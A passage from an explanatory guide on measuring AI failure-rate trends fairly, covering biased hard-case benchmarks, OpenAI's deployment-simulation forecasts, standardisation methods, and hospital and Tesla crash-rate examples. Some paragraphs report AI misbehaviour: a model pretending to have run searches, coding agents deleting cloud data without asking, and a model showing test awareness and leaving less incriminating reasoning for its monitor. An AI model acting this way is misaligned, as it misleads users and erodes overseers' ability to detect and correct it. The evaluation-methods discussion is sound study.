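OpenAI publishes a safety report called a system card with each major model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI's earlier "Standard" tests for disallowed content had become relatively saturated, so it introduced "Production Benchmarks", which use difficult conversations from real use. OpenAI built these around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change. To allow comparisons, it reruns earlier models and prints their scores in the same table as the new model's.

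The results of those comparisons depend on which old version OpenAI reruns. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updates that August, gives scores for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. On prompts about gore, the original version failed 39.6% of the time, the May update 20.3% and the June update 17.3%. The new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 23.5% of the time, so it did better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant but worse than the June update. OpenAI compared it with the June update, which seems right, since that was the version it was replacing.

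Building a test from one model's failures also biases the comparison against that model. Suppose models A and B each mishandle 1,000 of 10,000 ordinary prompts, including 400 that both mishandle. If a tester builds a test from A's 1,000 failures and each model repeats its earlier answers, A fails all 1,000 prompts and B fails 400. B appears to have 60% fewer failures, even though the two models fail equally often on the ordinary prompts. If the tester had used B's failures instead, A would have looked better by the same amount.

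In practice, A would pass some of the prompts on a second try, because its answers vary. That makes the comparison with B less unfair, but it also makes A appear to have improved since the tester collected the prompts, although nobody has changed it.

The tester can treat both models equally by using every prompt that at least one of them failed. Here that makes 1,600 prompts, and each model fails 1,000 of them. A third model whose failures were not used to choose the prompts would still have an unfair advantage.

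A developer normally builds such a test from its earlier models' failures, so the bias tends to favor the new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this for one set of adversarial prompts. OpenAI expected earlier models to score lower because the prompts were designed to defeat them. A worse result for the new model on this kind of test is therefore harder to dismiss than an improvement of the same size.

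The bias from selecting cases that earlier models got wrong is not always large. In its August card, OpenAI measured factual errors on two sets of conversations: one that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong, and one chosen to represent fact-heavy conversations in general. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each set. If selection had caused most of the gain, errors should have fallen much more on the flagged conversations.

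A more serious problem is that performance on hard cases may not predict performance in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared OpenAI's challenging prompts with live ChatGPT traffic over three releases. GPT-5.4 failed 6.7% of the challenging prompts about sexual content, but produced disallowed sexual content in 0.11% of live turns, a rate about 60 times lower. This gap matters for trends because the two rates often did not move together. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, failures on prompts about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, while the live rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000 turns.

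In 13 cases the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the challenging prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of them. Three of the six misses were about extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test could not have predicted a change in either direction.

### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI's alternative is to rerun ordinary conversations, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

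1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. The resulting rate is the forecast for the new model.
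5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to live traffic and compare the live rate with the forecast.

Drawing conversations at random keeps the mix of easy and hard requests the same as in recent use. Models also rarely label these conversations as tests. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the live ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% of those from conventional evaluations.

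### Checking the forecasts against live rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team registered one set of forecasts before the model's release in March 2026. After the release, they improved the simulator and registered a second set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. They also applied the method retrospectively to earlier releases. The paper reports a median error of 1.5 times, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

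The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes, while the challenging prompts got seven right. But its forecasts of GPT-5.4's rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation did better than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The second comparison favors the simulation, because it includes only categories where a forecast of no change was wrong by at least that factor, and nobody could have identified those categories in advance.

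Improving the simulator did not improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated before release that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 outputs. The revised forecast from the improved simulator was 36.5, which was further from the live rate of 63.4.

The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the live rate was 35.2, or 21 times higher. To find the source of such errors, they also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. That splits the error into two factors:

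forecast / live rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / live rate)

The first factor measures the effect of changes in the conversations, since the model and the simulator stay the same. The second measures how faithfully the simulator reproduces real use. The simulator caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulator, the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulator more easily than predict what users will ask. But successive GPT-5 models were fairly similar, and users might change their requests more after a bigger advance.

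### What the simulations found for newer models

For the July 2026 card, OpenAI simulated both GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on conversations from GPT-5.5's traffic. It compared the two simulated violation rates, which removes any error that affects both models equally. If the simulator misses a fifth of each model's violations, both rates are too low but their ratio is correct.

OpenAI forecast about the same overall rate of disallowed content for the two models. Only two categories changed significantly. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed mental health responses fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

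The company used a two-sided Fisher exact test, which gives the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if both models had the same true rate. It counted probabilities below 10% as significant and made no correction for testing several categories. With ten categories and no real changes, an analyst should expect up to one false alarm. Detecting changes in rare failures also takes many conversations. With about 80,000 per model, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% would only just reach the 10% threshold.

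OpenAI also compared GPT-5.5's simulated rates with its live rates and found a median error of a factor of 1.2. This measures how well the simulator reproduces a model already in use. OpenAI couldn't check the forecast for Sol this way because Sol had no live rates yet.

The forecast rise in sexual content is also doubtful because simulations gave the wrong direction for sexual content in all three releases studied by Williams and colleagues. Two of the live changes were small, but for GPT-5.2 the simulated rate fell by a third while the live rate rose by two thirds. OpenAI has since changed its simulator considerably, so this record may no longer apply. The same changes prevented OpenAI from fairly checking the forecasts in its GPT-5.5 card. It said it would prioritize making such checks possible for future cards.

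In September, OpenAI reported a simulation in which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each attempted the same 54,218 tasks, taken from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Another language model simulated the responses of outside tools, so that neither agent could damage real systems. An automated monitor looked for serious misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's, a 53% fall. Because there were so few flags, the true fall could plausibly be from about 30% to 69%, assuming the monitor mostly flagged the two models on different tasks.

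Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of attempts, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model showed such awareness, the fall in serious flags was about 57%. This suggests awareness does not explain the fall, although the exclusion can only remove tasks on which a model put its awareness into words.

The monitor also judged misalignment from each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the 53% may be misbehaviour the monitor could no longer detect. Giving both versions the same cases keeps the conditions constant, but the monitor can still detect a larger share of one version's failures than of the other's.

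### What old cases leave out

In a simulated conversation, the old model wrote all the earlier replies. The new model might have asked a question at the start that changed the conversation's direction, or made a mistake that affected everything after it. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That may not be true of long agent tasks, where one early action can change all the later ones.

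Log replay in driving has the same weakness. Engineers feed the recording of a real drive to new software and see what it would have done. The replay is accurate only while the new software drives much like the old. If the new software brakes earlier, the car behind still moves as recorded and may hit the simulated car, although a real driver would have slowed down. A simulator in which other road users react avoids this problem, but it has the same limits here as for replayed takeovers.

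People also change what they ask for, especially when a model improves. The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI's adjustments to the deployed models may explain some of that variation. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations to reduce the problem. Their sample also left out business customers, coding agents, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

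Very rare failures may not appear. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Most outsiders can't run the best version of this test because developers usually can't share private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates based on it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time. An outside evaluator could use WildChat to look for large differences, but not to confirm a 40% change in one category.

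Old cases also contain none of the new conditions. If a fleet has just started driving in snow, replaying last year's drives won't show how well it copes. Developers can partly solve this by running the old version on the new cases. For the imaginary fleet, they would drive the year-1 system on the year-2 roads, including any new snow. For a chatbot, they would have the old model answer conversations from the new model's deployment. The developer has to keep the old model running to do this, and gets the results only after the new model's release.

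## Splitting results by difficulty and fixing the mix

Outsiders can rarely rerun an old version, and companies don't always keep one. An analyst who has only the records can calculate a failure rate for each stratum in each period, then combine those rates using the same weights for every period. This is weaker than a rerun because it controls only for the conditions that someone recorded and doesn't correct for changes in supervision or reporting. But it works on ordinary operating data, including data from years ago.

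### Choosing the strata

With two strata, a change of mix moves the raw rate by a simple product:

effect of the mix = change in the hard share × (hard rate − easy rate)

For the imaginary fleet at year-1 rates, that is 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36 interventions per 1,000 miles. If either factor is close to zero, so is the effect, so an analyst can usually ignore a condition whose share of the exposure hasn't changed or one that makes little difference to the failure rate, and use the data for conditions where both factors are large.

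Strata should describe the job before the system starts on it, so they can't be based on the results. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a study of how consistently AI agents behave when they repeat a task, sorts 200 questions by the results of the four models it tests. Questions are easy if the models averaged at least 80% correct and hard if they averaged under 40%. This is reasonable for comparing models at one point in time, but not for measuring a trend. If an analyst sorted the questions again for each new generation of models, the failure rate would always be at or below 20% on easy questions and above 60% on hard ones, however good the models became. Most of the improvement would show up as questions moving from hard to easy, and standardisation would remove it as a change of mix.

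Setting the difficulty labels once and keeping them fixed helps. *DARE* (2026), which predicts how difficult software repairs are for coding agents, defines a task's difficulty as the share of agents that fail it. Relative difficulty was similar across groups of agents, so labels from one group can be useful for another. *DARE* still warns that a difficulty level depends on the agents tested as well as the task. The safest labels come from agents outside the trend, because labels from agents within it would bring back the bias of tests built from one model's failures.

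A difficulty label can also come from the task itself. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) groups generated problems by how many editable operations they contain. This count is the same for every model and is fixed before any model answers, but it did not rank the groups consistently by difficulty. Standardisation doesn't need a ranking, but the cases within each stratum must be about equally hard, and a count that ranks difficulty poorly may also group problems of unequal difficulty together.

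When a stratum is too broad, the mix of conditions inside it can change. Suppose 80% of the fleet's hard driving in year 1 was on city streets, at 0.80 interventions per 1,000 miles, and 20% was in construction zones, at 1.80, for the overall hard-road rate of 1.00. If the intervention rate then falls by 40% in both, but construction zones grow to 80% of the hard driving, the new hard-road rate is 0.2 × 0.48 + 0.8 × 1.08 = 0.96. An analyst with a single "hard" stratum would see a 4% improvement instead of 40%.

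Splitting too finely leaves too little data in each stratum. Four conditions with five levels each make 625 strata, so the fleet's 330 interventions in year 2 would average about one for every two strata. A later section covers how to estimate rates from so little data. I expect a few strata, built from the two or three conditions that changed most, to remove most of the distortion.

Sometimes comparing the stratum rates is enough to tell whether a change in mix fully explains a decline. *XDomainBench* (2026) tests language models on scientific questions that combine one to four fields. To check that a different mix of question types didn't cause the decline in scores, the paper reports each type separately. On one of its two measures, scores fell from 31.3% to 22.0% for factual questions, from 37.5% to 32.9% for reasoning and from 31.8% to 15.2% for multiple choice. Since scores fell for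 all three types, a change in their mix can't be the whole explanation. Results on the other measure are less consistent, because reasoning scores rose slightly, from 7.6% to 8.7%.

### Direct standardisation

For each stratum, let r₁ and r₂ be the failure rates in years 1 and 2, and let w be the stratum's share of the reference mix, the fixed conditions mix to which the analyst adjusts every period. Direct standardisation averages the stratum rates using those fixed shares:

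standardised rate in year 2 = Σ w × r₂

With year 1 as the reference mix, the fleet's figure for year 2 is

0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.114

The year-1 rate stays at 0.19, so the standardised rate fell by 40%, while the raw rate rose by 74%. The standardised year-2 rate estimates how often supervisors would have intervened that year if the fleet had kept the year-1 mix of roads.

*Age Standardization of Death Rates* (Anderson and Rosenberg, 1998) applied the same formula to the United States, with age groups as the strata. Between 1979 and 1995, the crude death rate rose by 3.3%, but the rate weighted by the country's 1940 age structure fell by 12.7%.

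A standardised rate is useful only when compared with another rate that uses the same reference mix. Anderson and Rosenberg used the same 1995 deaths to calculate a rate of 503.9 per 100,000 people with the 1940 weights and 918.5 with projected weights for 2000. The actual rate was 880.0. Similarly, the year 2 figure of 0.114 interventions per 1,000 miles is not the rate the fleet actually experienced.

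### When the reference mix decides the answer

The fleet improved by 40% on both kinds of road, so any reference mix gives a 40% fall. Real systems rarely improve this evenly. Suppose instead that the new software was much better on easy roads and slightly worse on hard ones.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-road rate | 0.10 | 0.04 | −60% |
| Hard-road rate | 1.00 | 1.10 | +10% |
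| Standardised to the year-1 mix (10% hard) | 0.19 | 0.146 | −23% |
| Standardised to the year-2 mix (50% hard) | 0.55 | 0.57 | +4% |

Both standardised results are correct. The system got better for a fleet that drives mostly on easy roads and worse for one that splits its miles equally between easy and hard roads. Its overall performance is unchanged when 37.5% of miles are hard. A company could choose whichever mix made its software look better.

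This has happened with official statistics. Between 1979 and 1995, the US cancer death rate fell by 33% among people under 25 and by 20% among those aged 25 to 64, but rose by 15% among those 65 and over. Anderson and Rosenberg found that the overall rate fell by 0.7% with the 1940 age weights and rose by 3.8% with the 2000 weights, which give the oldest group nearly twice as much weight. The changes within the three age groups are far more useful than either overall figure for understanding what happened to cancer death rates.

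For most of the 15 leading causes of death, the choice of standard made little difference to the trend. Anderson and Rosenberg report that the choice is partly arbitrary, and that the usual guidance is only to avoid a standard that would be abnormal for the populations in question. They also report that US agencies were using at least three standards, which confused readers and made extra work for the states, so the health department moved to a single one. AI developers would face the same problem if each chose its own mix.

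For a trend in an AI system, the analyst should choose the reference mix before seeing the results, and it should be close to the conditions the reader cares about. A city considering the fleet for its downtown needs weights based on downtown driving. The analyst can also easily repeat the calculation with the other period's mix. If the two answers have different signs, the analyst should report the results for each stratum instead of a single standardised rate.

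### Indirect standardisation

Direct standardisation needs a reliable failure rate for every stratum in every period. Indirect standardisation needs less. It takes the stratum rates from one period and asks how many events they would have produced in another period's exposure. If n₂ is the year-2 exposure in a stratum, then

expected events = Σ n₂ × r₁

ratio = observed events / expected events

The year-1 system would have needed 50 interventions on the fleet's 500,000 easy miles in year 2 and 500 on its 500,000 hard miles, for a total of 550. Supervisors made 330, so the ratio is 330 / 550 = 0.60. The fleet therefore had 40% fewer interventions in year 2 than the old system would have had on the same roads.

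The analyst doesn't need to know what kind of road each of the 330 interventions happened on. This helps when a company logs the conditions for all its mileage but reports its failures only as a total, or when there are too few failures to split by condition.

For comparing just two years, the method is as sound as direct standardisation. It amounts to using the year-2 mix as the reference, since both rates are applied to the year-2 miles. Comparing the year-2 ratio with the year-3 ratio is a problem, because each uses its own year's mix.

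### What went wrong with hospital ratios

Health authorities in several countries have used indirect standardisation to judge hospitals. The hospital standardised mortality ratio is a hospital's deaths divided by the number expected for patients like its own, multiplied by 100. A score of 120 means 20% more deaths than expected.

*Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* (Pouw, Peelen and colleagues, 2013) gives an example of two hospitals that treat patients equally well. Each admits 5,000 people a year. In both, 3% of urgent patients and 4% of non-urgent patients die, compared with expected rates of 6% and 2%. The hospitals differ only in their share of urgent admissions, which is 20% at hospital A and 80% at hospital B. Hospital A has 190 deaths against 140 expected, for a standardized mortality ratio of 136. Hospital B has 160 against 260, for a ratio of 61.

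The scores differ because each is a weighted average of the hospital's results in each stratum, with weights from the hospital's own patients. Both hospitals have half the expected death rate for urgent patients and twice the expected rate for the others. Hospital A's score is closer to the figure for non-urgent patients because most of its patients are not urgent. If both hospitals had been, say, 20% better than expected for every kind of patient, their different mixes wouldn't have affected their scores.

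*Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* uses the term "constant risk fallacy" for ignoring that a risk factor may act differently in different hospitals. The same mistake can distort a trend. In the table above, the uneven software has a ratio of 0.57 / 0.55 = 1.04 in year 2. If the company kept the same software in year 3 but went back to 10% hard roads, the ratio would be 0.146 / 0.19 = 0.77. An analyst who compared the two ratios would wrongly report that the software had improved by 26%.

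Pouw and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice at 61 Dutch hospitals. They calculated expected deaths from about four million admissions, using a separate statistical model for each of 50 groups of diagnoses. In 19 of the 50 groups, the effect of an urgent admission on the risk of death differed significantly between hospitals. They then recalculated each hospital's score as if it had the average share of urgent patients. Scores changed by −2.6% to +5.5%, and no hospital changed category (better than expected, as expected or worse).

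They got a less reassuring result with an index of patients' other illnesses. When they gave each hospital the average distribution of that index, eight of the 61 hospitals changed category. Seven of those eight scores moved by only a few points, but the eighth hospital's score went from 95 to 123 and its rank dropped from 23rd to 57th. Using each hospital's own four-year average instead of its 2009 distribution changed scores by between −18.6% and +4.8%.

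So the error was usually small but occasionally enormous. Pouw and colleagues note that it grows with the difference between the mixes. This is a problem for AI, where the mix can change a great deal in a year, whereas the share of urgent patients in Dutch hospitals was fairly stable from 2006 to 2009.

A second problem is that a label may not mean the same thing everywhere. *Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (2009) examined four English hospitals with scores from 88 to 140. The illness index and emergency admission were each related to mortality differently at different hospitals, which the paper credibly attributes to differences in how hospitals recorded illnesses and whom they admitted. It concludes that adjusting for such variables may increase the bias that adjustment is meant to reduce. Aylin, Bottle and Jarman replied in *Monitoring mortality*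 (2009). They accepted that poor coding affects the ratios but argued that the size of the effect is what counts, and that the critics had illustrated it with an extreme, artificial example. Aylin and colleagues worked at the unit that produced the ratios, so they had an interest in defending them, but their point about size is fair.

A later case shows the effect can be large enough to matter. In *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, Mohammed and Stevens (2013) investigated an English hospital trust whose score rose from 99 to 118 in a year, which officially made it a high-mortality trust. They plotted observed and expected deaths separately and found that observed deaths had been fairly stable, but expected deaths had fallen, especially at one of the trust's two hospitals.

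Either that hospital's staff were recording fewer of their patients' illnesses, or the patients had become healthier and were receiving worse care. The first explanation fitted better, because recorded diagnoses per patient had fallen while patients' average age had barely changed and they were staying longer. Mohammed and Stevens couldn't say how much of the increase came from the change in recording.

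An AI developer could make the same mistake. If the fleet's software labelled 100,000 of the hard miles in year 2 as easy, expected interventions would drop from 550 to 460 and the ratio would rise from 0.60 to 0.72. Mohammed and Stevens recommend plotting the ratio's numerator and denominator separately, which needs no extra data and would show which one had changed.

### Splitting the change into two parts

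Standardisation removes the effect of the mix. Sometimes a reader wants to know how large that effect was. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two raw rates into a part due to the stratum rates and a part due to the mix. With p₁ and p₂ as a stratum's share of exposure in each year, the formula is

change in raw rate = Σ ½(p₁ + p₂) × (r₂ − r₁) + Σ ½(r₁ + r₂) × (p₂ − p₁)

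The first sum multiplies each change in rate by the stratum's average share. The second multiplies each change in share by the stratum's average rate. For the original fleet, with its even 40% improvement, they are

rates: 0.7 × (−0.04) + 0.3 × (−0.40) = −0.148

mix: 0.08 × (−0.4) + 0.80 × (+0.4) = +0.288

Better software lowered the intervention rate by 0.148 per 1,000 miles, and harder roads raised it by 0.288. The net effect was a rise of 0.14, from 0.19 to 0.33.

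The first section of this reference gave different numbers for the same fleet, −0.22 for the software and +0.36 for the mix of roads, because they come from changing the roads first and the software second. In the other order, the software accounts for −0.076 and the roads for +0.216. Kitagawa's figure for each factor is the average of its values in the two orders.

She also offered a three-part version, which for the fleet gives −0.076 for the rates, +0.36 for the mix and −0.144 for the interaction between them. The interaction is large because the software's biggest absolute gain was on hard roads, where the company also added miles. The two-part version is easier to explain, but it splits the interaction equally without any deep reason. Neither version identifies causes. If the company drove more hard miles because the software had improved, then the improvement also indirectly caused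 the +0.288.

*Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two-part method is a special case of a regression technique that economists use to study wage gaps. The regression version can handle variables that don't fall into categories, such as traffic density. Kitagawa's method is easier for outsiders to use because it needs only the shares and rates, which a company could publish without releasing any trip logs.

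### Anthropic's coding sessions

In Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code, debugging fell from 33% to 19% of sessions in seven months. If 30% of debugging sessions and 20% of all others failed (invented figures), moving 14% of all sessions out of debugging would lower the overall failure rate from 23.3% to 21.9% with no change in the agent. The product at the start of this section gives the same drop, 0.14 × 10 = 1.4 percentage points. That is a modest effect for such a big change in use, but with a gap of 40 points between the two kinds of session, it would be 5.6 points.

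The study's estimate of average task value rose by 27% overall, but by at least 32% in each of building, operating software and fixing, which together made up roughly two thirds of all sessions. Either the remaining third gained much less, or people moved towards lower-priced kinds of work. Kitagawa's method could separate these two effects, given the average value of each kind of session at the start and end of the period.

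Anthropic also used stratification to learn whether a user's expertise affects success. Because experts might choose different tasks, the researchers compared sessions that matched on kind of work, range of estimated value, month, subject and whether the user had a software job. They counted a session as a "verified success" if a classifier judged the task done and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Among sessions that ran into trouble, the rate rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts.

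These results don't show whether the agent improved. Comparing only sessions from the same month removes any change over time, which was the right choice for a question about users. To measure a trend, an analyst would instead compare sessions from different months that match in kind of work, range of value and level of expertise. Anthropic reports that success rates rose over the seven months both for people in software jobs and for everyone else, but this raw trend combines the effects of newer models, more practised users and the move away from debugging.

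The expertise ratings would also be awkward to use for splitting results in a trend. Claude assigned them after reading the whole session, partly based on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the reverse. A user may therefore look less expert because the session went badly. Some of the gap between novices and experts could come from the rating itself, and a better model might change how expert its users appear.

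### Conditions with no earlier exposure

None of these methods can adjust for a condition that occurs in only one of the periods. If the fleet first drives in snow in year 3, its year-2 failure rate in snow is undefined because it drove no miles in snow that year. Direct standardisation to the year-3 mix needs that rate, and so does the expected count in indirect standardisation. The analyst can still standardise to the year-2 mix, but snow then has a weight of zero, so the result leaves it out.

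Adding strata reduces overlap, the extent to which the same conditions occur in both periods. *Direct risk standardisation* reports that each of 146 English hospitals had no patients with some combinations of characteristics. The reference weights a hospital could use often added up to less than 0.8. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 lets the calculation go ahead but gives each hospital a slightly different reference mix, which direct standardisation is supposed to prevent.

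The paper groups patients by predicted risk of death, so that a few bands replace thousands of combinations. Two of the eight worst hospitals under the conventional method were not among the worst 40 under the new one. Bands of predicted risk could also work for AI tasks, but they wouldn't help with snow, because a model fitted to dry roads gives no basis for predicting how the system would perform in it.

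A chained comparison deals with new conditions by linking neighbouring periods, much as statistical offices do when new products enter a price index. Suppose the fleet starts driving in snow in year 3 and continues in year 4. The analyst compares years 2 and 3 on easy and hard roads only, and years 3 and 4 on all three. If the successive ratios are 0.60, 0.90 and 0.80, the chained ratio for year 4 against year 1 is

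0.60 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.43

This lets the fleet's conditions change completely over a decade, as long as each pair of neighbouring years has enough in common. There are several costs:

- The first year in a new condition never counts. If the fleet needed 5 interventions per 1,000 miles in its first winter and 2.5 in its second, the chain would record only the halving. A company that kept entering conditions it handled badly could show steady improvement.
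- Errors accumulate. Three independent links with a standard error of 10% each give a chained ratio with an error of about 17%.
- The result no longer refers to any fixed set of conditions, so nobody can say what kind of driving the 0.43 describes.
- The chain can drift. Take the uneven software from the table, and suppose that in year 3 the company restores both the original software and the original roads. If each link uses the earlier year's mix, the ratios are 0.146 / 0.19 = 0.77 and 0.55 / 0.57 = 0.96. Their product is 0.74. The chain reports a 26% improvement in a fleet that is exactly where it began.

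Using the average of the two years' mixes in each link removes the drift in that example, though not in every longer chain. A direct comparison of the first and last years, on whatever conditions they share, is a useful check on the chain. Shorter links have more similar mixes at each end, so the choice of weights matters less, but they also contain fewer events. *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* (Vaupel and Canudas Romo, 2002) proves a formula for the limiting case, where the periods shrink to an instant. The formula splits the change in an average into a direct part and a part due to the changing mix.

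### Tesla's Autopilot crash rates

Standardisation is much less certain when the stratum rates are missing. From 2018 Tesla published quarterly crash rates for cars using Autopilot, which steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches, and for cars using only active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The Autopilot rate was 43% lower on average. But people used Autopilot mainly on freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and Tesla did not break the rates down by road type.

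Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, used other studies to fill in missing data on road mix and crash risk. In a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, compared with 30% of other miles. In a larger study of 3,500 ordinary drivers, there were 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall assumed that this ratio also held for Teslas with Autopilot on or off.

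For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's Autopilot rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. The calculation is

freeway rate = 23.9 / (0.93 + 0.07 × 2.01) = 22.3

other roads = 22.3 × 2.01 = 44.9

standardised rate = 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6

The last line uses the ordinary drivers' mix, with 28% of miles on freeways. The same steps raise the rate without Autopilot only slightly, from 48.8 to 49.5. Across all 11 quarters, the adjustment cut Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%, and Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate in two of them.

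Tesla's raw comparison was clearly unfair, but the 10% figure is much less certain because it depends heavily on the borrowed ratio. If crashes were 1.5 times as frequent off freeways, the same calculation would give Autopilot an advantage of about 26%, and at a ratio of 2.3 the advantage would disappear.

The ratio depends on what counts as a crash. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed. Goodall used the closest available match, a broader category that combined severe and police-reportable crashes. For airbag crashes alone, the study of ordinary drivers found slightly more per 100 million miles on freeways (29) than elsewhere (26). With those figures, Autopilot would still have an advantage of 47%. They are based on only about nine crashes, so Goodall had good reason to prefer the broader category, but the example shows how little can be concluded from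 the data.

Goodall also adjusted for age. A survey of 424 Tesla owners found few in the youngest age group, which has the most crashes. Reweighting the Tesla drivers to match the ages of US drivers in general raised the crash rates by about 11%. Goodall used the same survey for both groups of miles, so the adjustment raised both rates by the same proportion and did not change their ratio. It would affect a comparison with the general public, but Goodall considered that comparison impossible without a clearer definition of a crash.

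The adjustment can't correct the trend either. Goodall had one estimate of the mix, from early 2018 and mostly from around Boston, and applied it to every quarter, which multiplied each Autopilot rate by the same factor of 1.6. The rate therefore fell by 20% between the third quarter of 2018 and the first quarter of 2021 with or without the adjustment. If drivers began using Autopilot on harder or easier roads during those years, the adjusted rates still include the full effect of that change.

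*A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that Tesla later revised the underlying figures. In January 2023, the company changed its past Autopilot crash rates by between −10.8% and +12.7%, citing double counting and crashes in which no restraint had deployed. It also merged the two groups of miles driven without Autopilot. In 8 of 11 quarters, the merged rate was higher than both of the rates it replaced. An average of the two would fall between them, so the crash or mileage counts must have changed too. If Tesla had published those counts for each mode, by road type and quarter, the borrowed ratio would have been unnecessary and readers could have checked the revision.

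## Weighting driving exposure against a human benchmark

Tesla's crash rates were hard to adjust for road type because the company published no mileage by type of road. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage for small squares of the map, so analysts can work out how often human drivers crash in the same places. This method, called exposure weighting, counts some miles more heavily than others so that one group's mix of driving conditions matches another's.

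### Weights and effective sample size

Each stratum gets a weight:

weight = stratum's share of exposure in the reference mix / its share in the data

In year 2 the imaginary fleet drove half its miles on easy roads and half on hard ones. To match the year-1 mix of 90% easy and 10% hard, each easy mile gets a weight of 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 and each hard mile a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The 30 easy-road interventions count as 54 and the 300 hard-road ones as 60. The total is 114 in a million weighted miles, or 0.114 per 1,000, which matches the result from direct standardisation. Weights are more convenient when there are thousands of strata, or when a statistical model estimates a separate weight for each trip.

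Unequal weights cost precision, because the result leans on part of the data. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted miles that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here w is the weight of each mile, and the sums run over all miles. For the fleet this gives

1,000,000² / (500,000 × 1.8² + 500,000 × 0.2²) ≈ 610,000 miles

The formula assumes that every mile is equally noisy, which is rarely true when failures cluster on hard roads. For rare events, summing over the events instead of the miles is safer. The 330 interventions are then equivalent to 114² / (30 × 1.8² + 300 × 0.2²) ≈ 119 equally weighted ones. The adjusted rate has a standard error of about 9%, compared with 5.5% for the raw rate.

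### When the conditions barely overlap

Suppose the fleet had driven only 1% of its million miles on hard roads, and an analyst wanted to estimate its rate for a mix that is half hard. Each hard mile would need a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would drop to about 40,000 miles. A few unlucky days on those 10,000 hard miles could determine the estimate.

If the data being weighted include no hard miles, calculating a weight for those miles would require dividing by zero. A program that skips the missing condition will still produce an estimate, so the analyst has to check for gaps before weighting. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate more stable when there is little overlap, but it leaves part of the mismatch in place. If a condition has no overlap, the analyst has to drop it and narrow the claim.

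Overlap also affects which group to reweight. People drive everywhere in Los Angeles County but Waymo covers only part of it, so reweighting Waymo's miles to match the whole county would need data from streets its cars have never used. Reweighting the human miles to match Waymo's is feasible because there is plenty of human data from the places Waymo has driven. The result describes how people would do on Waymo's routes, but not how Waymo would do across the whole county.

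### Human drivers as a gauge of difficulty

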